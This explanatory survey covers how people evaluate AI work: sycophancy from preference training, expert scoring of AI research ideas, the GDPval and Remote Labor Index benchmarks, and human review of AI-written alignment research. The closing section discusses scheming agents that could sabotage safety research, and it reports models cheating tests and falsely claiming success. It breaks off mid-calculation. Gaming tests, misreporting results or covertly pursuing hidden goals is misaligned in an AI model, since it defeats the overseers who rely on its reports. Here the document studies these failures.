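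It is less clear whether training on approval makes models sycophantic in the first place. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence as mostly observational and says that it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. To find where sycophancy originates, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on each of three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of their sycophancy score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

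One of the largest increases came after preference training. The model OLMo 3 sided with users' stated opinions 81.8% of the time after that training, and 93.5% of the time after a further stage that rewarded answers software could verify. Human approval therefore can't have been the direct cause of this increase.

These results count against the simple explanation that raters like flattery and RLHF therefore teaches models to flatter. They bear less directly on the GPT-4o update, because Yang and colleagues' models learned from fixed sets of compared answers, by methods such as direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model without having it search for new outputs that score well. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, and none learned from its own users' ratings. Human approval may also have indirectly influenced the fine-tuning stage. Developers often take their example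 answers from existing models, as OpenAI says it does for some of its own, and those models may already have learned to please raters.

Language models now often replace human raters during training, and a developer can build a preference for agreement into the instructions these models receive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using grades from an automated judge. When the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

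Sycophancy also varies with the information a model has about the user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality was someone else's, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. An annotator who judges answers to isolated questions may therefore approve a model that behaves differently once it has a user's history.

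## AI research ideas scored before and after being carried out

A research proposal describes work that nobody has done yet, so a reviewer who scores one is predicting how the work will turn out. To test such predictions, three researchers at Stanford University had experts score proposals from people and from a language model. They then paid other researchers to carry out some of the proposals, and recruited reviewers to score the results. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones before the work was carried out, but not after.

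### Scoring the proposals

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) covered only new ways of prompting language models, because a researcher can test such an idea in a few months without much hardware. Its seven topics included bias, safety, mathematics and uncertainty. Forty-nine experts each wrote one proposal within ten days, for $300 and a chance at a $1,000 bonus. They spent 5.5 hours on it on average, and 37 of them thought of the idea on the spot. On average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the AI's ideas were compared with experts' ordinary ideas, not their best.

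The AI proposals came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each topic, the system searched for related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas, about 200 of which were distinct. It then ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs. The 49 top-ranked ideas formed one group, and Si picked a second group of 49 by hand from the same output. Seventeen ideas were in both groups.

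People and the AI system wrote their proposals to the same template, from problem statement to fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The top-ranked AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words to the human proposals' 902. This may have helped the AI a little if these reviewers, like many other raters, favoured longer text.

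Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the proposals came from. They spent about half an hour on each review and scored the proposal from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the system | AI ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
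| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Both groups of AI ideas scored significantly higher for novelty, whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The hand-picked ideas also scored significantly higher for excitement on all three tests. The system's own top-ranked ideas did so on two, but not when each idea counted once (p = 0.08). Neither group differed significantly in feasibility or expected effectiveness on any test.

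Overall scores correlated strongly with scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with scores for feasibility (0.10). A proposal that looked hard to carry out could therefore still get a good overall score.

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarter of ideas, then checked whether the other half agreed on which were top and which were bottom. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same measure gives 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024, two large AI conferences. Conference reviewers can read the results of the experiments, which probably makes agreement easier. When agreement is this low, the score of any single proposal is unreliable, though an average over dozens of proposals can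 still be informative.

### Carrying them out

For the second stage, reported in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers who had published about 15 papers each on average. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea from that person's preferred topics, without saying whether a human or an AI had written it. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 received AI ideas. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers, also unaware of each idea's source, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

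| Score | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Difference between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 (p = 0.025) |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 (p = 0.001) |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 (p = 0.003) |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 (p = 0.004) |

Before the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards, they scored lower on all four. This final difference was not significant when each project counted once, with p-values from 0.175 to 0.586. It became significant for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality when the researchers counted all 181 reviews separately, but four or five reviews of one project are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general. The change in each project's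 score gives a clearer result than the final scores because it removes some of the variation in quality between ideas.

### One idea from proposal to result

One of the AI ideas, called Differential Confidence Mapping, was meant to make a language model's stated confidence match how often it is right. The model would compare pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is France's third-largest city?", and pick the one it was more confident of answering correctly. Software would turn many of these comparisons into a map, then adjust the model's confidence in a new answer based on where the question fell on the map. Reviewers gave the proposal 6.0 for novelty, 6.0 for excitement, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall.

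The researcher who built the new method tested it on GPT-4o against two existing methods. One applied a simple statistical correction to the model's stated confidence, and the other asked the same question several times and used the rate of agreement among the answers as the confidence. At its best setting, the new method had an average error in confidence of 0.006, compared with 0.004 for the simple correction and 0.019 for repeated questions. Repeated questions did best on accuracy and on a second measure of error. The new method did best only at deciding which questions to skip, scoring 0.8 against 0.7 and 0.5, and that score fell to 0.6 when the researcher changed one parameter slightly.

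Reviewers of the finished paper still found the idea novel (6.3), but gave it 3.5 for excitement, 2.3 for effectiveness and 2.3 overall. A 3 for effectiveness meant roughly as good as existing methods. The proposal's reviewers could judge whether the map was new and sounded plausible, but they could not know that a much simpler correction would do about as well.

Reviewers of proposals often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of finished projects nearly always discussed the results. They also noticed missing comparisons, thin analysis and high computing costs, which reviewers of proposals had seldom mentioned.

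Sometimes the reviewers predicted well. One human proposal was to help models with mathematics by storing solutions to smaller problems and retrieving them later. Its reviewers gave it 3.0 for expected effectiveness. When a researcher tried it, the method lowered accuracy in most of the tests, and the new reviewers gave it 2.6.

Across all the projects, expected effectiveness correlated with later effectiveness scores at 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For overall scores, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.16. The most striking correlation was −0.32, for the excitement of AI ideas, but with only 24 projects a correlation has to reach about 0.4 in either direction to be statistically significant. Low agreement among reviewers also pulls these correlations towards zero, because random variation in either set of scores obscures any relationship between them. The proposal scores were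 poor predictors here, but the study is too small to show that experts can't predict results at all.

### Other explanations for the fall

The AI ideas that people carried out had started with unusually high scores. Reviewers had given them 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for all the system's top-ranked ideas and 5.57 for the hand-picked ones. The human ideas that people carried out had started lower than human ideas in general, at 4.83 compared with 5.10. Scores depend partly on luck, so high-scoring ideas tend to score lower the next time, and low-scoring ideas higher, even if nothing else has changed.

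A rough correction for selection is to measure each group's drop in score from the average of all 49 of its proposals. AI ideas then lose about 1.4 points for effectiveness and human ideas lose 0.3, which reduces the difference between the drops from 1.8 to about 1.1. Selection could therefore explain about two-fifths of the original difference, or less if the chosen AI ideas really were better than the rest.

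Dropouts could also have affected the selection. Sixty-six researchers started and 43 finished. One stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons, though a dull idea may have made some of them more willing to quit.

Participants changed the AI and human proposals about equally often, on average 3.1 and 2.9 times per project. But they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six AI projects and in no human ones. One AI proposal had impressed its reviewers with a plan to have native speakers judge the outputs, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that this hadn't been done. When Si and colleagues left out all six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Such changes also partly reflect flaws in the proposals, since the instructions had asked for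 ideas that someone could carry out within three months.

Participants spent about 19 fewer hours on AI ideas than on human ones, so some of the papers based on AI ideas may have been weaker because less work went into them. But reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the proposal. *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes more generally that carrying out an idea tests the skill of whoever does it as well as the idea. Random assignment balances skill between the groups, but only roughly with 43 people.

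The two stages also used different groups of reviewers, though their backgrounds were similar. Each group reviewed both human and AI work, so a harsher second group would have lowered both sets of scores. Harsher reviewing therefore can't easily explain why only the AI ideas scored lower on novelty, excitement and effectiveness in the second stage.

The second set of scores also came from human reviewers. They could see benchmark results when they scored effectiveness. The change in novelty scores is harder to explain, because a method's novelty doesn't depend on whether it works. Reviewers may have recognised older work once they saw the details, or counted papers that came out between the two stages. Disappointing results may also have lowered their opinion of everything else. Changes in novelty and excitement scores had a correlation of 0.74, and translation raters' scores for separate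 criteria also move together.

Conference-style review is also somewhat inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Nobody has shown which of the 43 projects other researchers will eventually find useful.

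Even so, the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is hard to dismiss, and their higher scores as proposals were poor evidence that they would produce better research. The study does not establish that the human ideas were better. It also covers only prompting research and ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it can't show how well a 2026 model's ideas would do.

### Checking predictions against benchmark results

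*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used measured results instead of a second human verdict. It took pairs of ideas from conference papers and tested whether human experts and an AI system could pick the idea that had done better on a set of benchmarks. The system, which combined a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a search for related papers, chose correctly for 64.4% of the pairs about language processing, far more often than the experts did. Guessing would give 50%, so even the system was often wrong. All the ideas had been good enough to publish, which may have made them harder to rank than raw proposals.

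Two projects supply more outcomes of this kind. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards, and describes such results as very hard to predict. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) records the measured effect of 288 ideas proposed by language models, and compares it with the predictions of five leading models. Researchers could ask human experts to score the same ideas and test how well the scores predict the measured effects.

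*HindSight* (2026) restricted an idea generator to papers published before a certain date, then checked whether its 200 ideas matched papers that came out afterwards. Ideas that a language model had rated as more novel were less likely to have a match (correlation −0.29). This supports the Stanford result less than it first appears to, because the ratings came from a model rather than people, and because an idea that nobody else pursues may be bad or just original, so the test partly penalises novelty.

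### Agents that carried out their own ideas

Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents do the research as well. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

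Both rejected it, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet they had found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, interesting, and similar to their own early approaches. The agents completed nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But they tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and wrote long papers about the negative findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

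If the authors had judged only the opening hypotheses, they would have had little warning of this. The cause was different from the one in the Stanford study, where experienced people carried out the AI's ideas and the results still disappointed reviewers. In this case, good starting ideas produced little because the agents handled them badly.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. But both papers deserved rejection, and without good papers for comparison, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

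The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The study also covered only two papers, and some of the researchers who ran it were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers published the reviews for others to check. When they repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent found more realistic data but again ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the one it chose.

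## Expert comparisons of AI and professional work

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test in which experienced professionals compare an AI system's work with that of someone in their own occupation. The Remote Labor Index, released a month later, measures whether a client would accept an AI system's work on a freelance project. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two tests. In February 2026, the best model's work on GDPval was as good as the professional's or better in 74% of comparisons, while the best system on the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work on 4% of projects. Both tests compare AI work with a professional's, so at least one of these figures must be a poor guide to professional work in general.

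### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the 44 occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, they took up to five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They used GPT-4o to classify tasks, and counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency, need only a computer. The occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers and order clerks.

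People from these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work the professional produced. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation spreadsheet using a supplied price list and World Health Organization standards that the manager must find online. The tasks took professionals about seven hours on average. Reviewers checked each task at least three times to confirm, among other things, that it was typical of the occupation and that a colleague could do it with the information given. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, and the main results come from those.

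Professionals from the same occupation graded each deliverable. They read the request and the files, compared unlabeled AI and human versions, and picked the better one or called a tie, which took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving nine verdicts per model on each task. Some graders may still have guessed the source, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

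### Wins and ties

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, but many published figures also count ties. At launch the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. The paper also describes this as "just over half" of the tasks, which must be a mistake. OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), gives "just under half".

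The February 2026 scores show how much the treatment of ties can matter. They too come from human experts.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 29% | 71% |

The Pro version leads by 10 points when only wins count and by 3 when ties are included. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Brand and Burnham's comparison, charts wins alone by default, so a reader could see 60% there and 74% elsewhere for the same model. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's version. The combined share of wins and ties measures how often the AI's work was at least as good, provided that a tie means equal quality and not that the grader missed the difference.

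The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test on the public tasks, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. This version compares models only with one another, so its ranking can't show how any of them would do against a professional.

### How far the experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human one. For two graders with scores *H*₁ and *H*₂,

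agreement = average of (1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|)

Identical verdicts count as full agreement, a win and a tie as half, and opposite verdicts as none. By this measure, agreement between experts was 70.8%. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts' verdicts. Its agreement with the experts was 65.7%.

The five-point gap is more significant than it looks because graders would often agree by chance. Suppose two graders ignore the content and each give a model 40% wins, 10% ties and 50% losses. They will reach opposite verdicts 40% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.5). One will call a tie when the other doesn't 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), which counts as half a disagreement. Their agreement is then 1 − 0.40 − 0.09, or 51%. On these assumptions, the experts were about 20 points above chance and the automated grader about 15.

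Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak work is easier to tell from a professional's, which is surely part of the reason. But chance agreement also rises when a model loses most of its comparisons. If a model loses 90%, wins 5% and ties 5%, graders who assign verdicts at random in those proportions will still show 86% agreement.

Like other measures of agreement, these figures don't show how often the preferred deliverable was correct, since the experts could all have missed the same wrong formula. The automated grader was trained to match the experts, so it would tend to miss the same errors. It also agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that language models favour their own outputs.

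### What the graders responded to

Graders explained their choices in writing, and the researchers categorized the explanations for comparisons that four of the models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently announced files but didn't supply them. GPT-5 had the fewest failures to follow instructions and lost mainly on formatting.

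Claude had the best overall score and led on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 came first. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. These results don't prove that graders put appearance before accuracy, because different file types come from different occupations and tasks, and the researchers ran Claude through its own website, which had a feature for creating files.

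An experiment with GPT-5's instructions gives better evidence. The researchers told the model to convert its documents to images, inspect them for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix what it found. This eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points. Formatting may not account for the whole gain, because the new instructions, though mostly about layout, also included comparing the work with the request.

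Graders were right to care about black squares on a page, since a page like that is unfit to send to a client. But they notice black squares immediately, while they have to search a spreadsheet to find a wrong cell reference.

### Preferring work and accepting it

A rater's preference between two deliverables does not show whether either would be accepted as meeting the job's requirements. The better of two bad quotations is still unusable, and a sound report can lose to an excellent one.

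To examine the second possibility, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in GDPval comparisons it had lost. Roughly 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. In 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first and thought GPT-5's version was better. The remaining 48% or so were for work that was usable but weaker than the professional's.

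GPT-5 lost about six in ten comparisons, so the catastrophic cases among its losses made up roughly 2% of all its deliverables. The true share could be higher because the follow-up covered only losses, and a deliverable could easily have won despite a dangerous mistake that the first grader missed.

The difference matters for OpenAI's estimates of time saved. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than professionals did, not counting time to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues also modelled a professional who lets GPT-5 try once, reviews the result, and does the task alone if it isn't good enough. Working alone takes 404 minutes on average. With GPT-5, review takes 109 minutes, and 61% of the time the professional then needs another 404 minutes to do the task. The average is about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With the older GPT-4o, this approach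 would have been slower than working alone.

This calculation assumes that the professional keeps GPT-5's version exactly when it would have won. The severity ratings suggest that people could often keep work that lost the comparison. But an unnoticed error in work they keep may cause problems later, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimate leaves out catastrophic mistakes.

### The Remote Labor Index

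The test in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes whether the work is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, created the index together. Most of its 240 projects are past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. One job was to make a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Each project includes a brief, input files and the professional's deliverable. Freelancers took 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

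A rater compares the AI deliverable with the professional's and chooses one of three verdicts:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well, or is of significantly lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall than the professional's.

Three people rate each deliverable, and the majority decides the verdict. The automation rate is the percentage of projects with a verdict of 2 or 3. At launch, an agent called Manus had the highest rate, at 2.5%, or six projects.

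The 94.4% agreement between raters that Mazeika and colleagues call high reliability is about what chance would produce. If each rater accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random, two of them would agree 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The reasons for rejection are much more convincing evidence of reliability, because they include defects that a rater needs no special skill to spot. Of the AI deliverables, 17.6% had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including 8-second videos where the client had asked for 8 minutes.

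Raters spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each of these verdicts. That is enough time to judge an empty file, but it may not be enough for a nearly professional set of building plans. Mazeika and colleagues expect raters to agree less as the work improves.

In a separate exercise, raters saw two AI deliverables for the same project and chose the one closer to being acceptable. Newer models generally did better than older ones, but clients would have rejected nearly everything from both. A company that looked only at those preferences would have seen steady progress and might have missed how little of the work was ready to use.

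Human graders' acceptance of AI work has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers the results up to July 2026, and *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports the leaderboard as of 10 November.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
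| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The second-placed model in November, Claude Opus 5.5, had 21.3%, so the latest jump belongs to one model.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human raters with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to accept about 3% of the work of four earlier systems, as the human raters had. The judge then accepted far too much work from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly.

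One architecture project shows how this can happen. The client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been rendered from was crude and had no surface textures. Catching this meant opening the 3D file, which the judge couldn't reliably do. A convincing picture used to be a fair sign of a competent 3D model, but it no longer is, because image generators can make one without a 3D model. GDPval's automated grader faces a similar risk. OpenAI measured the grader's agreement with experts on AI models from 2025 or earlier, so anyone who uses it on later ones is extrapolating.

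### Why the scores are so far apart

The gap appears even when the same model is tested on both benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval with ties included, but no more than 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, according to the copy of the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page. The GDPval run used a higher reasoning setting, which helps but is very unlikely to account for a 68-point difference.

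The software around the model accounts for some of the low early scores. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems on the index had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Even after the researchers extended the time and installed more programs, Claude Opus 4.5 reached only about 4%. By July each system had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $30 at launch. Because the old and new models ran in different set-ups, we can't tell from the published scores how much of the rise came from the models themselves.

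Asking raters whether work is acceptable, rather than which work they prefer, probably explains little of the gap. Both scores require work at least as good as the professional's. If about half of GPT-5's losses on GDPval were usable, asking only for acceptable work would have raised its score, unless many of the deliverables that won were unfit for use. The follow-up covered only losses, so it couldn't rule that out. Raters on the index also knew which deliverable was the professional's, whereas GDPval's graders could at most guess. That may have made the index stricter, but neither study tested this.

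GDPval win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, but success on the index stayed level or rose slightly as projects took professionals more hours. Longer projects alone are therefore a poor explanation.

The kind of work is a better explanation for the difference in results. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as text or office documents, while the index has more video, 3D modelling and design. The few successes when the index launched included written reports and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval tasks, but also logos and sound editing. With at most six successes per system, this evidence is only suggestive. To separate the causes, researchers would have to run one model with the same tools on both sets of tasks, and have the same blinded raters say which deliverable they prefer and whether they would accept the AI's.

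### From tasks to jobs

A high GDPval win rate is good evidence of how a model will perform on more tasks of the same design. If professionals in the same 44 occupations wrote another few hundred self-contained requests, and the same model attempted them with the same tools, expert graders would probably prefer its work about as often as before. This is a substantial finding because so many people do work of this kind. The evidence is weaker for any one occupation, because five tasks are too few to judge performance in nursing, for example, and results varied widely between occupations.

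Training could also change what a win on GDPval indicates. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and it did. The gain may reflect real skill, but earlier experiments with human approval are a reason to check the winning deliverables for errors after such training.

OpenAI itself describes limits on extending the result to whole jobs. In each GDPval task, the model gets one request and submits one result, with no questions, feedback or second draft. Graders rated 89% of the released tasks as well specified. The test excludes work that depends on proprietary software, personal data, unwritten knowledge or conversation with other people. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out where the data was and what format to use. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before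 knowing whether a brief is the right document to write. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that involve teamwork or contact with the client, so it doesn't test this kind of work either.

To support a claim about a whole job, evaluators would need to sample what someone in that job does over several weeks, including vague requests and interruptions. The people who depend on the work would have to judge whether they could use it, and the evaluators would have to record the time spent checking it and any serious errors found later.

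Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch uses for human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but that doesn't mean 65% of their work was usable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small research organisation, so a claim about accountants or nurses would need the same test in their workplaces.

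## Human review of AI-written safety research

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some researchers want AI agents to do more and more of this work while people review the results. The reviewers would be the raters, and the most important untested case would be a future system more capable than any they have seen. If they wrongly judge such a system safe, the mistake may come to light only after the system has done serious harm.

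### The plan, and why nobody can try it out first

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described a modest version of the goal in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), in which people only have to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than they can, rather than solve every alignment problem themselves.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, sketch how such a programme might run. They think it could go badly wrong.

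1. People confirm that a first agent, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Agent 0 and human researchers look for ways to align the more capable Agent 1, and collect evidence on whether they have succeeded.
3. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work, partly on the same research for Agent 2.

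People hand over more of the research to each new agent. They hope each agent will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so that the earlier agent can still do the research needed to align the new one.

The company with the customer-service assistant could wait for real insurance questions and have raters check 300 answers. But a developer can't safely test whether a very capable agent would do serious harm by giving it the chance. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, small models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activations. Someone then has to extrapolate from these results to behaviour that nobody has observed.

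Other sciences also extrapolate, and they often correct their mistakes later. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 persuaded them otherwise. That mistake did no harm, but a developer who wrongly concludes that Agent 1 is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

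Developers get some feedback from weaker systems. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. But a method that works on those models might not work on a system that does neither.

### Errors that reviewers would miss

Bowkis and colleagues ask what could happen if the agents are not scheming and the research appears to succeed. They leave aside two ways the plan could fail. A scheming agent could sabotage the research, or people could fail to find a way to align the next agent, though in that case they would at least know they had failed.

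A task is *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and *fuzzy* if it doesn't. People judge some fuzzy tasks well. Almost anyone can recognize a picture of a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The worry is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Reviewers of alignment research have to decide how much an experiment on a small model says about a large one, for example, or whether a new method has made a model more honest or only raised its score on honesty tests.

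Even work that looks clear-cut involves judgements of this kind. An agent that tests another model for misbehaviour has to choose what to look for, build a situation that might bring it out, interpret the transcript and decide what to report. If developers train agents on reviewers' verdicts, the agents will learn to make these choices in ways that reviewers approve of.

Human researchers make mistakes too, and they also write to persuade reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to find:

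- Training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers miss. This reason has the best experimental support, from the study with time-limited raters.
- Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is a test. This could also work the other way, because a strange mistake can be glaring, like the 8-second videos that AI systems submitted to the Remote Labor Index.
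- Agents built from the same model share training data and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They are therefore likely to make the same mistakes, and agreement between them is weak evidence.
- Agents can write papers faster than people can read them carefully. Reviewers may come under pressure to hurry.
- Solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all. That is a forecast, and today's systems can't confirm or refute it.

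The paper offers these as reasons to expect a problem and doesn't compare error rates in AI and human research. It does cite results from coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But the testers knew that any claim of success had to be false, an advantage that reviewers of real research wouldn't have.

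### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, an error in that theory could undermine all of their evidence at once.

Suppose that reviewers start with a 20% probability that the agent is scheming, and that the agent passes all ten tests described in the ten papers. An agent that isn't scheming always passes. There is a 10% chance that the theory behind the tests is false, in which case a scheming agent always passes too. If the theory is true, a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. The chance that a scheming agent passes any one test is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1, or 55%, and each paper correctly reports this figure.

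A reviewer who treats the papers as independent will multiply 0.55 by itself ten times and get about 0.0025. The probability of scheming then appears to be

(0.2 × 0.0025) / (0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06%

But the tests are not independent. A scheming agent passes all ten with probability 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, which is about 0.101. The correct probability of scheming is

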